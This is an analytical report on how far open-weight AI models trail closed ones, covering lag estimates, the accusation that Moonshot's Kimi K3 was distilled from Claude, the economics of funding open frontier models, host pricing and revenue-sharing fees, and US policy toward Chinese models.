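Mozilla's estimate uses METR's measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For closed models, this length doubled every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models should handle tasks 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long as open ones. Claude Opus 4.6 managed about 12 hours, which implies about 7 hours for an open model of the same date.

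In Mozilla's fit, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla calls the fit a simplified reproduction, and small errors in the doubling times would change this estimate a lot. If the true doubling times were 4.5 months for open models and 5 for closed ones, catching up would take three years.

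### What the scores leave out

Most of these estimates probably understate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, than on public ones. A likely reason is that their developers work harder at raising public scores. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, reports many complaints of this kind about Alibaba's Qwen3.5. He also objects to average scores, because a model can match the leaders overall while failing badly at one thing that matters to a customer.

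In Mozilla's September comparison, open models' results varied widely by task. Kimi K3 ranked first at building web pages, based on blind votes by developers. On professional office tasks, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

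Real work is harder to score, but the little evidence available also suggests that open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing a chart or building a data tool, with about as much guidance as a new employee would get. No model reliably met Epoch's standards. According to Mantell and Stewart, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open ones struggled even with those.

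Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Testers with secret questions often use an outside host instead of the developer's own service, and a careless host can lower a model's score.

The lags also leave out the models that closed developers keep private for safety, business or competitive reasons. These include some of their strongest, and Epoch AI gives this as a second reason its figure may be too low. The omission matters less to customers, who choose among models on the market, than to a government that wants to know how long after an ability first exists anywhere it will be free to download.

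### What a follower can draw on

A developer can catch up by several routes, and only one of them strictly requires somebody else to publish weights.

A trailing developer can use published methods. Moonshot's Kimi K2 closely follows the design DeepSeek described for V3, although Moonshot trained its own weights. Methods usually become public along with open weights, but a developer can publish either without the other. Rivals also work out unpublished methods. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance and sells it widely, and the others then identify what it did and copy it. Lambert thinks ideas spread faster among Chinese developers, who build openly on one another's work, than in Silicon Valley, where friends share them in conversation after work.

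A follower can also start from another developer's weights and train them further, which does require an open release. It can distil another model by training its own on that model's answers, which takes only a paid account with a closed service. It can also find better algorithms of its own or buy more computing power.

Most open developers are weakest in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that only about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, while most has gone to the United States. By Epoch AI's estimates, other advantages have helped some models make up for this. DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 scored about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet from three months earlier (142.2 and 142.0), but took about an eighth as many operations to train. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh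 as many training operations, though Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

The extra efficiency could have come from published methods, distillation or the developers' own ideas, and the totals do not show how much each contributed. They also cover only the training of the finished model. A leading company spends a great deal on experiments that fail, and a follower can skip many of them once it has seen what worked. Lambert is surprised that followers have stayed so close to companies with far greater resources. He suggests that each further step in performance may require multiplying the computing power, so that even a large advantage produces only a modest lead. More training does not guarantee a lead either. Epoch AI's equally speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4 is more than seven times its figure for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored lower.

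### The accusation that Kimi K3 copied Claude

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot unveiled K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. In a post on X quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), he wrote "We have information" to that effect but did not say what the information was. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that the administration was defending open-weight models that same week, so its complaint was about how Moonshot had made K3, not the release of the weights.

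China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Both statements could be true, because developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the dispute is over whose answers Moonshot used.

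Dean Ball does not think distillation explains K3. OpenAI would gain from action against distillation, so his doubts carry some weight.

The dates also suggest that Fable had a limited role. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot unveiled K3. Moonshot must have been well into training a model that large by then. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have shaped only the last stages of training. But those stages can matter a great deal, since Z.ai credits them with all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2.

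K3's results were not as good as Fable's. By Raschka's count, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, level with GPT-5.5, which was released on 23 April. K3 therefore showed no general ability that it could only have gained from Fable. Moonshot could still have copied Fable, since a copy is often worse than its original.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers indirect evidence for the accusation. K3 did well on general tests but badly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would get plenty of good material on coding and general knowledge but little on attacks, which would produce a pattern of scores like K3's.

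They would look the same if Moonshot had not trained K3 much on hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leaders at hacking than in general, so followers are not always weakest where the filters are strictest. K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model at network attacks within months of K3's release, so Moonshot evidently found some way to teach what Claude's filters block. Moonshot may have used its own training exercises. It could also have learned from GLM-5.3, which anyone could download from late August, but that is a guess.

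The Decoder adds that Kratsios accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under American export controls. If he was right about both accusations, outsiders cannot tell from K3's scores how much each advantage helped. Records of which accounts sent Anthropic large numbers of similar requests would be much better evidence, as would K3's training data.

Lambert thinks a large part of the catching up comes from distillation, with open developers constantly training on the outputs of the best closed models. But he expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for success, so another model's answers are less useful.

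Whatever the truth about K3, a Chinese developer could distill closed models just as easily without releasing its own openly. If it does release its model, anyone who downloads it also gets whatever the model learned from the closed ones.

### Models built on other developers' weights

A few developers have built good models on another developer's open weights, though leading models built this way would be stronger evidence that open weights help others catch up. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1 along with smaller Qwen and Llama models it had trained on R1's answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, the best of these smaller models beat OpenAI's o1-mini at mathematics. That April, Nvidia released a model it made by shrinking Llama 3.1 405B and training it to reason. Nvidia reported that this model performed about as well as R1 at well under half R1's size.

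Neither DeepSeek nor Nvidia needed open weights to become capable of training models. DeepSeek already had R1 and used Qwen and Llama to make cheaper versions of it. Nvidia saved the cost of training a very large base model, which is the benefit the claim predicts. Ukraine's national model, built on Google's Gemma, and the Singaporean one, built on Apertus, probably would not have been possible without that kind of saving. Both projects aimed to serve a particular language or country rather than to reach the frontier.

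Moonshot and Z.ai built today's best open models, K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, on their own base models. General estimates of the lag are based on the best open model, so building on other developers' weights has done little directly to shorten the lag, though it helps developers further back get closer to the open leaders.

Even there the effect is incomplete. Mistral's Large 4 came out about three months after K3's weights and still scored lower. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, at 175 days behind the closed frontier at release, which leaves it about three months behind K3.1 Pro. If followers needed only weights, any rich company could match the best open model within weeks by downloading it, but many have reasons not to. Amazon presents Ergo as an alternative to Chinese models, so it could hardly build Ergo on one. A company that starts from K3 also has to accept K3's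 licence. Others might prefer to learn how to train their own base model, even if the result is worse at first.

Supporters of open models often point to the number of derivatives, which are models that other people have made from a published one. In spring 2025, Alibaba counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. This shows that many people found Qwen easy to obtain and alter, and that its licence did not deter them. The count is consistent with Lambert's observation that Qwen has replaced Llama as the default model for research.

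The count does not show how many of those people caught up, because it includes compressed copies that run on laptops and students' quick fine-tunes that nobody else uses. Lambert found that Qwen is far from dominant among the largest models, so a count across all sizes reflects mostly small ones. The count also does not show what people would have done without Qwen, since many could have used Llama or Gemma. It misses models that companies build privately or whose origin they do not disclose, and these may include some of the most valuable. A better count would include only derivatives that clearly outperform the original at some task on private tests.

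### Whether open models stay behind

Lambert calls the position of open models "perpetual catch-up". In February 2026 he estimated that they trailed closed models by a steady six months or so, and he expected the lag to stay between six and nine months. He thinks people exaggerate when they claim, as they do every four to six months after a new release, that open models have never been closer. Closed models keep improving, so by the time an open model can do a job, the best closed models can do more valuable work.

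Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that open models are catching up with closed ones faster than they used to. They divide the history of language models into three eras, in which progress came first from larger models, then from reasoning, and then from agents that carry out long tasks. They chose different benchmarks for each era, because a benchmark is no longer useful for comparing models once they all score near the maximum, and they ran most of the tests themselves. The time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next.

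The two findings are compatible. Cloutier and colleagues measure the time to match one fixed model, whereas Lambert compares open models with the leaders at the time, who keep improving. If followers copy each advance twice as fast but leaders also advance twice as often, followers stay the same number of advances behind. Three eras also allow only two comparisons, which is very little evidence for a rule about halving.

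Open models have done somewhat better since February than Lambert expected. On Raschka's measure, K3 trailed by about three months at release and K3.1 Pro by about two. Mozilla found a gap of only five points on Epoch AI's general index on 1 September, compared with an average of eight in the spring. But on Epoch AI's stricter rule, the average lag in the spring was six months, exactly Lambert's figure, and the lag on hacking has barely changed since July. K3.1 Pro also looked much less impressive once Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests. Lambert's claim that open models remain behind is well supported, but his range of six to nine months now looks too long for general ability, unless private tests show that K3.1 Pro's scores overstate its ability.

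Lambert thinks open models could still win through a basic innovation, such as a way to merge expert models trained separately by different groups, or a hundredfold fall in the cost of training. At present, most improvements by small contributors remain in separate models. With a merging method, thousands of these contributors could together build a model that none of them could afford alone.

### How to measure what open release adds

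How far open models lag is a poor measure of what openness contributes. On 20 April 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with open weights, and Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max without them. Epoch AI scores them at 151.6 and 150.2, a difference well within the margin of error, so the two Chinese developers were about equally far behind the American leaders. If Moonshot had kept K2.6 private, it would have been just as close to those leaders, but the best model available for others to download would have been worse.

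A more useful measure would be how much computing power a developer saves because others have published their weights. Researchers could train models to a fixed score on private tests in four ways, with and without an open base model, and with and without the answers of a stronger closed model. Suppose the results were these, with training from nothing set at 100:

| | No open base model | Open base model |
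|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 100 | 20 |
| Distillation | 40 | 15 |

Open weights would save 80 units for a developer that does not distil, but only 25 for one that does. An experiment that tested only open weights would therefore greatly overstate their value to a developer that can also buy answers from Claude. Comparing the four versions would also show how much more followers would depend on open weights if distillation were banned.

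A public laboratory could run this experiment with small models, though the proportions might differ at the size of K3. The experiment would not measure how ideas spread, which may matter more than the saving on a base model. Researchers could study that by listing important advances and recording how long rivals took to reproduce each one, then comparing advances released with weights and a full description against those the developer kept secret. OpenAI explained little about how it trained its first reasoning model, and DeepSeek needed about four months to match it. If rivals generally reproduce published advances in one month and secret ones in four, open release considerably speeds up everyone behind the leader. If both take about as long, something else limits followers, most likely chips or skilled people.

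## Who would pay for open models at the frontier

The developer of an open model has to pay for the next one out of what it earns or raises, however useful the model is to other people. The Takshashila Institution estimated the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at about $200 million. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data, the most expensive training run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

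### What a near-frontier model costs

Developers rarely publish what a model cost, but outsiders can make a rough estimate. Epoch AI converts the number of operations in a training run into dollars with this formula:

Cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, according to DeepInfra, a company that hosts models. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token of text. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, the run would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. That would be 13 million chip-hours and $26 million if each chip ran at 40% of Epoch AI's figure for peak speed (989 trillion operations a second) and cost $2 an hour.

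The final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. When reports put the cost of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at $4.6 million, chief executive Yang Zhilin replied that this was "not an official number" and that research and experiments made up a major part of the cost (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including only about $500 million for final training runs. If Moonshot had the same ratio, K3 would have cost about $260 million, which is close to Takshashila's figure. The two figures may be close by chance, because a follower can skip some of the leader's failed experiments.

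Closed developers spend far more than open-weight developers. Awesome Capital (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on computing. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's computing spending was more than ten times that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so the two Chinese companies together spent less than $680 million on computing.

### What open developers earn

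Revenue at the main Chinese developers of open models grew very quickly in 2026. The table combines figures from LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) and Sacra, with yuan converted at the rate LatePost used.

| Developer | Revenue received in 2026 | Annualised revenue in August | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
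| Z.ai | $142 million, January to June | $1.6 billion | $66 billion |
| MiniMax | $117 million, January to June | Over $800 million | – |
| Moonshot | – | $1 billion (outside estimate) | $50 billion |
| DeepSeek | $71 million, January to July | – | $74 billion |

The annualised figures are ambiguous. LatePost explains that ARR can mean either steady subscription income over a year or all income from a recent period, including one-off projects, scaled up to a year. Z.ai and MiniMax have not clearly said which they use. If Z.ai multiplied one month's income by twelve, it took in about $133 million in August alone, nearly as much as in the whole first half of the year. That would be remarkable growth, but later months might not match it.

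Most of the money for open frontier models comes from the developers' own paid services. Customers could get the models elsewhere, but many find it easier to subscribe. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert said demand is very high for the coding subscriptions that Moonshot and Z.ai sell, even though the models are open. He expects most people to choose a cheap, ready-made product over figuring out how to run a model themselves.

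Openness may also have created the demand. According to Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones.

Revenue doesn't guarantee profit, though, because a model developer has to buy more computing power to serve more customers, while a software company can add another for almost nothing. Moonshot's pause in subscriptions after K3's launch shows how quickly demand can outgrow supply.

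### Hosts that never paid for training

A company that hosts someone else's open model pays for computers and staff but not for training. Suppose serving a million tokens costs anyone $2, and a developer that spent $200 million on training expects to sell 100 trillion tokens before the model goes out of date. The developer needs another $2 per million tokens to recover the training cost, so it has to charge $4. A host can charge just over $2 and still make money. If the host takes half the customers, the developer has to spread the same $200 million over half as many tokens and charge $6, which drives away more customers. If the developer cuts its price to $2 instead, it recovers none of the training cost.

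Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a plain MIT licence, so hosts can sell access to it without paying Z.ai. These prices come from DeepInfra's *GLM-5.2 Pricing, Benchmarks, and Cost Comparison* (2026), updated in November. The last column gives the cost of 500 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens, before any discount for repeated input.

| Seller | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
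|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $1.40 | $4.40 | $1,140 |
| DeepInfra, list price | $0.75 | $2.40 | $615 |
| CoreWeave | $0.62 | $2.42 | $552 |
| DeepInfra, promotional price | $0.56 | $1.80 | $461 |
| Multiverse Computing | $0.17 | $0.54 | $139 |

DeepInfra is advertising its own service, but Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* confirms the prices of the three cheaper hosts.

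Avoiding training costs is only part of the reason some hosts charge less than Z.ai. Some also store the weights in a less precise form, which makes the model cheaper to run but can lower its quality. Multiverse Computing serves the model through its own compression system, and DeepInfra advises customers to check output quality before they switch. Most hosts match Z.ai's price, and at least one charges much more. A developer can therefore keep customers who value convenience or trust the original version, but it can't count on keeping those who shop around.

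### Fees from hosts

Revenue gates are meant to bring the developer some of this money. Moonshot is asking for up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google make from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The talks were at an early stage in August. Outlook Business reports that smaller cloud companies have already signed similar agreements, and that the Chinese firm Chinasoft International announced one in July.

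In the earlier example, a host that pays 30% of its revenue to the developer must charge at least $2.86 per million tokens to cover its $2 computing cost. It can still undercut the developer's $4 price, but the developer now gets 86 cents. The host's lowest price would match the developer's only if the fee rose to 50%.

Whether such a deal helps the developer depends on where the customer would otherwise have gone. If Moonshot keeps 40 cents of each dollar its own service takes in, it loses 10 cents on the dollar when a customer moves to a host that pays it 30%. But if Moonshot had no computers to serve that customer, the whole 30 cents is extra income. The deal is therefore much better for a company short of chips than for one with plenty.

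DeepInfra's prices are weak evidence that the gate works. It sold K3 for only 5% less than Moonshot did, but GLM-5.2 for 46% less than Z.ai did, even at list price. Its discount was 17% on Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with no such fee, according to figures in Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*. Eleven hosts undercut Moonshot on that model. K3 is also much bigger and harder to run, so the fee may not be the only reason for the smaller discount.

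Tencent Tech's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* noted that K3's hosts clustered closely around Moonshot's price in August, although their computing costs must differ, but it found no evidence that Moonshot had fixed the price. By November, ten of the 29 K3 listings on OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page still charged Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. But the listing with the most traffic charged $9.60 for output. Its customers paid an average of 14 cents per million input tokens after discounts, while customers of the listings at Moonshot's price paid at least 51 cents. The gate may have slowed the undercutting, but it did not stop it.

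Large clouds are harder to charge than small hosts. Tencent Tech explains that a bank may buy K3 from a cloud as one item in a discounted contract worth tens of millions of dollars. Moonshot and the cloud then have to agree how much of the revenue came from K3. Moonshot would also need to audit the cloud's token sales without seeing customers' data. An agreement also creates a transaction that the American government could block, and Interconnected thinks Moonshot has increased that risk by asking for payment.

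Tencent Tech calculates that if clouds sold $1 billion of Kimi a year, an average share of 20% would bring Moonshot $200 million. By Takshashila's estimate, that would pay for one frontier model. But Moonshot can demand 30% only while its model is hard to replace. Clouds pay no such fee for DeepSeek V4 Pro or Tencent's Hy4, so they could switch customers to either model if it were nearly as good.

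### Investors and share offerings

For now, investors provide far more money than hosts do. Moonshot raised over $2 billion in May 2026 and more than $3.5 billion in July, according to *Moonshot AI's Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion* (Lv, 2026). That is enough for more than 25 models at $200 million each, though Moonshot also has to pay for computers to serve its customers. It has since filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing that it hopes will raise another $3 billion.

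A $50 billion valuation is 50 times Sacra's estimate of Moonshot's annualized August revenue. Investors who pay that much expect profits to grow enormously. Their money supports the open releases only temporarily, and they could press Moonshot to charge hosts more or to close its best model. DeepSeek, which long relied on Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, may face the same pressure, since LatePost reports that it is generally expected to go public in the first half of 2027.

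Some of Moonshot's investors have other reasons to want a good model. Alibaba and Tencent have cloud businesses that can rent out computers to run it. China Mobile, which joined the May round, is a state-owned telephone company, so some public money is already involved.

### Companies that profit from something else

Lambert wrote in March 2026 that very few businesses have a financial reason to build open models, and called Nvidia the exception. Nvidia could easily gain more from wider use of AI than a model costs to build. If it kept half of each extra dollar of chip sales as profit, it would recover the cost of a $200 million model from $400 million in extra sales. That is only about 0.04% of the world's annual spending on AI data centres and equipment, which is approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI.

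Nvidia has already spent much more than that on open models, though not all of it on training them. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face in September. The purchase gives Nvidia the main site where people find and download open models, and a strong interest in keeping it busy, but doesn't commit the company to training a frontier model. Nvidia also sells chips to the closed developers, so it would have to be careful if its free models began to take so much of their revenue that they ordered fewer chips.

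Cloud companies have a similar motive. Alibaba and Amazon can publish a model and rent out the machines that run it, but their competitors can rent out machines to run the same model without having paid to develop it.

Meta's advertising profits could pay for open models for years. At Takshashila's estimate of the cost per model, the $14.3 billion Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI would cover about 70 models. Lambert doubts that cheaper complements are enough reason for Meta to keep spending once staying competitive costs billions. Meta's decision to sell access to Muse Wonder while publishing an older model suggests he is right about its best models, at least for now.

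### Ball's warning about "full AI communism"

Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks open weights threaten investment in AI generally. Investors pay for training because they expect the developer to charge for the result. If a free model of similar quality always appears soon afterwards, they may not get their money back and will stop investing. The state would then be the only source of new models. In the post quoted by Scientific American, Ball called such a world "full AI communism" and "a dystopian hellscape".

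The argument's strength depends on how long a closed developer's lead lasts. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $200 million a month after running costs, until an open model matches it and the profit disappears. The developer needs a five-month lead to break even. If open models catch up in two months, it loses $600 million.

By that arithmetic, investors should already be worried, since K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on a general index when its weights came out. But the leader's profit does not disappear as soon as an open model catches up, because customers take time to move, an average score can hide large differences on the work they care about, and the leader may have a better model by then. Buyers were still paying much more for Claude Fable in July, when Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens, compared with $15 for K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and 87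 cents for DeepSeek V4, according to Fortune (2026).

Ball's claim also has a gap between its two halves. Open developers have to recover their training costs too, and hosts can undercut them directly. If free models made training unprofitable, a company like Moonshot would probably run out of money or close its models before Anthropic stopped investing. Closed developers could then raise their prices, which would make investment attractive again. Open models could drive out private investment permanently only if somebody kept funding them at a loss.

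The funder need not be a government. Google paid for Android and Chrome for years because they brought people to its search engine. Lambert cites them as free products that a profitable business funded to defend itself, though he adds that AI is "still nothing like this". If a government did pay for a model and published it under a permissive licence, it would have little control over what people did with it. State funding of this kind is much closer to public research than to state ownership of the whole industry.

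### Linux, wider use and competition

Linux shows that free technology can attract investment. Anyone can copy it, yet companies have invested heavily in the servers, cloud services and technical support around it. IBM paid about $34 billion in 2019 for Red Hat, whose main product was a version of Linux. Companies are making similar investments around open models. Gillin reports that the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for $7.5 billion in August 2026, weeks before Nvidia bought Hugging Face.

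But Ball could cite the same purchases, because Stripe and Nvidia paid for businesses that distribute models, not for companies that train them. A large model also can't yet be built from many small contributions, the way Linux was. The Linux example shows that investment can move elsewhere, but not that enough of it would pay for the next training run.

Open models can increase investment by giving more firms something to build on. According to Fortune, Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent Composer 2, and the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling, its own open model. Both companies could spend their money on improvements instead of on building from scratch. Some of that spending might otherwise have gone to a closed developer, so the net effect on investment is uncertain.

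Competition from open models may also force closed developers to improve faster. If an open model will soon match last spring's closed one, the closed developer has to stay ahead to keep charging high prices. This only partly answers Ball, because a small threat to profits can encourage a company to invest in staying ahead, but a large enough threat makes that investment not worthwhile.

### Investment in 2026

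So far, investment has grown along with the use of open models. Open models' share of token traffic through Vercel, a service that connects developers to many AI models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Spending on AI data centres and equipment continued to grow, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's computing budget is growing fourfold a year.

Closed developers still collect nearly all the revenue. Mozilla estimates that open models do a third of the work for 4% of the revenue, which means closed models earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of work.

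These figures count against the claim that open models have already driven investors away. But without open models, investment might have grown even faster, or more slowly because fewer people would have used AI. Companies also order data centres well in advance, so spending in 2026 partly reflects what investors believed before K3 existed. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, so total spending is weak evidence of whether people are still willing to pay for the next frontier model.

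A better test would be how investors react when a strong open model appears unexpectedly. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 became widely known. But investors seemed more alarmed by how little R1 had cost than by its licence, and Nvidia sells chips rather than models. Researchers would need to compare closed developers' funding before and after several such releases, ideally separating the effect of open models from that of cheap closed ones.

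Mozilla's estimate is less reassuring about open developers. Hosts keep part of the 4% that open models earn, so the developers depend mainly on investors who hope for later returns or on income from other businesses. Ball's worry about investment applies more to them than to OpenAI.

### Sharing the cost among firms

Firms that benefit from open models could pay for one together. If the more than 270 signatories of the July letter split the cost of a $200 million model equally, each would pay about $740,000. Nvidia or Microsoft could easily pay that, but a small non-profit could not, so larger signatories would have to contribute more.

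A firm can use the finished model whether or not it helped pay for it. A software company that would gain $5 million from the model is better off paying its $740,000 share than having no model, but better off still if the others pay and it does not. One solution is a conditional pledge, under which nobody pays unless the pledges reach $200 million. A firm that thinks the project will fail without its money then has a good reason to join. But in a group of 270, most firms would assume that the others could manage without them.

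Members could get extra benefits, such as a few months' early access or a say in which languages and skills the model covers. This would make paying more attractive but the model less of a public good, at least until the early access ended. Members would also need to agree to keep paying for new models, because each one would be out of date within a year.

Revenue gates already spread the cost in a different way. Tan and colleagues note that "light dues" charged to ship owners sometimes funded lighthouses, the textbook public good, and suggest that AI could end up with a similar system. Moonshot's fee works much like this, since hosts that make money from the model help pay for it while researchers and ordinary firms use it for free. But a host can avoid the fee by switching to a model whose developer charges nothing.

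### Public computing power

Governments have paid for open models before. Tan and colleagues describe how the BigScience project trained BLOOM, an open alternative to GPT-3, on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. Their other examples include EleutherAI's work on Summit, a US government supercomputer. Lending computers to outside groups requires less of a state than running an AI company.

A government may be able to supply the computing for the final training run. OpenEuroLLM's allocation of more than 10 million chip-hours is not far below the rough estimate of 13 million for K3. But if final runs are only about a tenth of research computing, a project developing its own methods would need well over 100 million chip-hours. It would also need experienced staff, money to improve the model after training, and enough computers to serve the public. A government that pays only for the training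 run should expect something like Apertus, which is useful but well behind the best models.

Four models a year at $260 million each, the cost of a model like K3, would come to about $1 billion. The United States, China or the European Union could afford this, but few smaller countries could do it alone. Such a programme would still have to produce better models than the ones private developers already publish for free. It therefore makes much more sense as insurance in case those developers stop than as an immediate replacement for them. Giving researchers and non-profits public computing power would cost much less and would keep people ready to build such models.

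### Smaller and more specialised models

Lambert expects open models to shift to other uses. He argued in March that developers of frontier open models would have less to spend and that only a few would survive, because they lacked strong economic reasons to continue. He would like more small models that do one to three tasks extremely well. Closed agents could use them for repetitive work, and he thinks they could be ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper than the best closed models.

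A company could adapt such a model with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change its behaviour without full retraining. The company could then use one adapter to process invoices and another to sort support requests, both on the same base model. Developing these models costs far less than trying to keep up with the frontier, so universities, firms and governments could pay for many of them.

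So far, funding has not gone the way Lambert expected. Since March, Moonshot has raised billions of dollars, and Meta, Mistral and Amazon have all published large models. But the money came from investors and from companies with other income, so it hardly disproves his point that the reasons for building these models are weak. Small models also could not replace a frontier model that researchers can study.

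### What would show that open models can pay their way

Moonshot's prospectus, once public, should be much better evidence than its annualised revenue. It would have to show what hosts paid the company, what it earned from its own service after computing costs, and what it spent on research, including failed experiments. The hosts' fees and service income together would need to cover the cost of new models without more money from investors.

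Moonshot has been releasing a new model about every three months, so each has little time to earn back its cost. If Moonshot keeps 40% of its sales after running costs, it needs $500 million in sales over three months to recover $200 million. That is an annual rate of $2 billion, which is twice Sacra's estimate for August and equal to Moonshot's target for the end of 2026. Moonshot would need less in sales if hosts paid it fees or if the next model reused most of the previous one, as K3.1 Pro did. It would need more to cover staff and rising training costs.

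Two or three generations of near-frontier models, each published promptly and funded by income from the one before, would be convincing evidence that frontier open weights can cover their costs. One profitable quarter would not be enough, because a company can temporarily improve its accounts by delaying the next training run. The evidence would be stronger if the developer did this under a licence like MIT, which lets hosts undercut it. If it succeeded only by collecting fees, frontier open weights could cover their costs only as long as developers could keep the largest hosts from using them for free.

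## Whether Washington and Beijing will let the releases continue

A developer with a reason to publish a frontier model and the money to train it still needs its government to allow the release. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing could end those releases by ordering Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba to keep their weights private. Washington cannot give Chinese companies that order, but it can restrict which models American businesses use, and it could try to stop Meta, Nvidia or Amazon from publishing theirs. Both governments have allowed frontier releases, but in 2026 officials in both capitals worked on ways to limit them.

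### What Washington considered in July

Kimi K3 revived an argument inside the Trump administration about how to keep American firms from relying on Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises Axios reporting, describes several measures that officials had already explored. The Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and had circulated draft rules based on its powers over technology supply chains. Security officials had considered warning businesses about Chinese models. A proposed executive order would have made American companies guarantee the security of any Chinese model they hosted and accept liability if someone compromised it.

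Officials who worried about innovation blocked all of these ideas, but by July several of those officials had left. The administration now leaned towards discouraging Chinese models gradually, through government purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public warnings, an approach one source called "slower and more durable" than a ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. David Sacks objected that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", and the industry's open letter followed within days.

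Blacklisting would probably do less than its supporters hope. The Entity List mainly restricts what American firms may supply to a listed company. Z.ai is already on it, under the name Zhipu, and Americans can still download its models. A listing could still hurt a developer by cutting it off from American chips and software, or by making cautious companies avoid its products. Liability for hosts would affect more users, because most people rent access to open models instead of running them themselves. A large cloud company might drop Chinese models rather than guarantee a system it did not build. But a firm that runs a model on its own servers might not count as a host.

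### What Washington did

In August, the administration became more permissive about testing. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that a new framework for checking the cybersecurity risks of advanced models would exempt open-weight models. They cited three people familiar with the policy, which the White House had not yet published. The framework was voluntary and focused on the best models from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

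The exemption made some practical sense at the time, because open models were weaker at hacking than the best closed ones and a voluntary American scheme had little hold over a company in Beijing. But the exemption depends on how a developer releases a model, not on what the model can do, so it becomes harder to defend as open models improve. Amodei had asked for mandatory tests of both open and closed models. CAISI did later assess an open model, GLM-5.3, but only after Z.ai had published it.

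A White House technology strategy published the same month did not mention open weights. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the strategy named 15 critical areas and listed 12 subfields under artificial intelligence and autonomy. The omission is weak evidence of a decision either way, because the strategy describes its lists as incomplete and the White House still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

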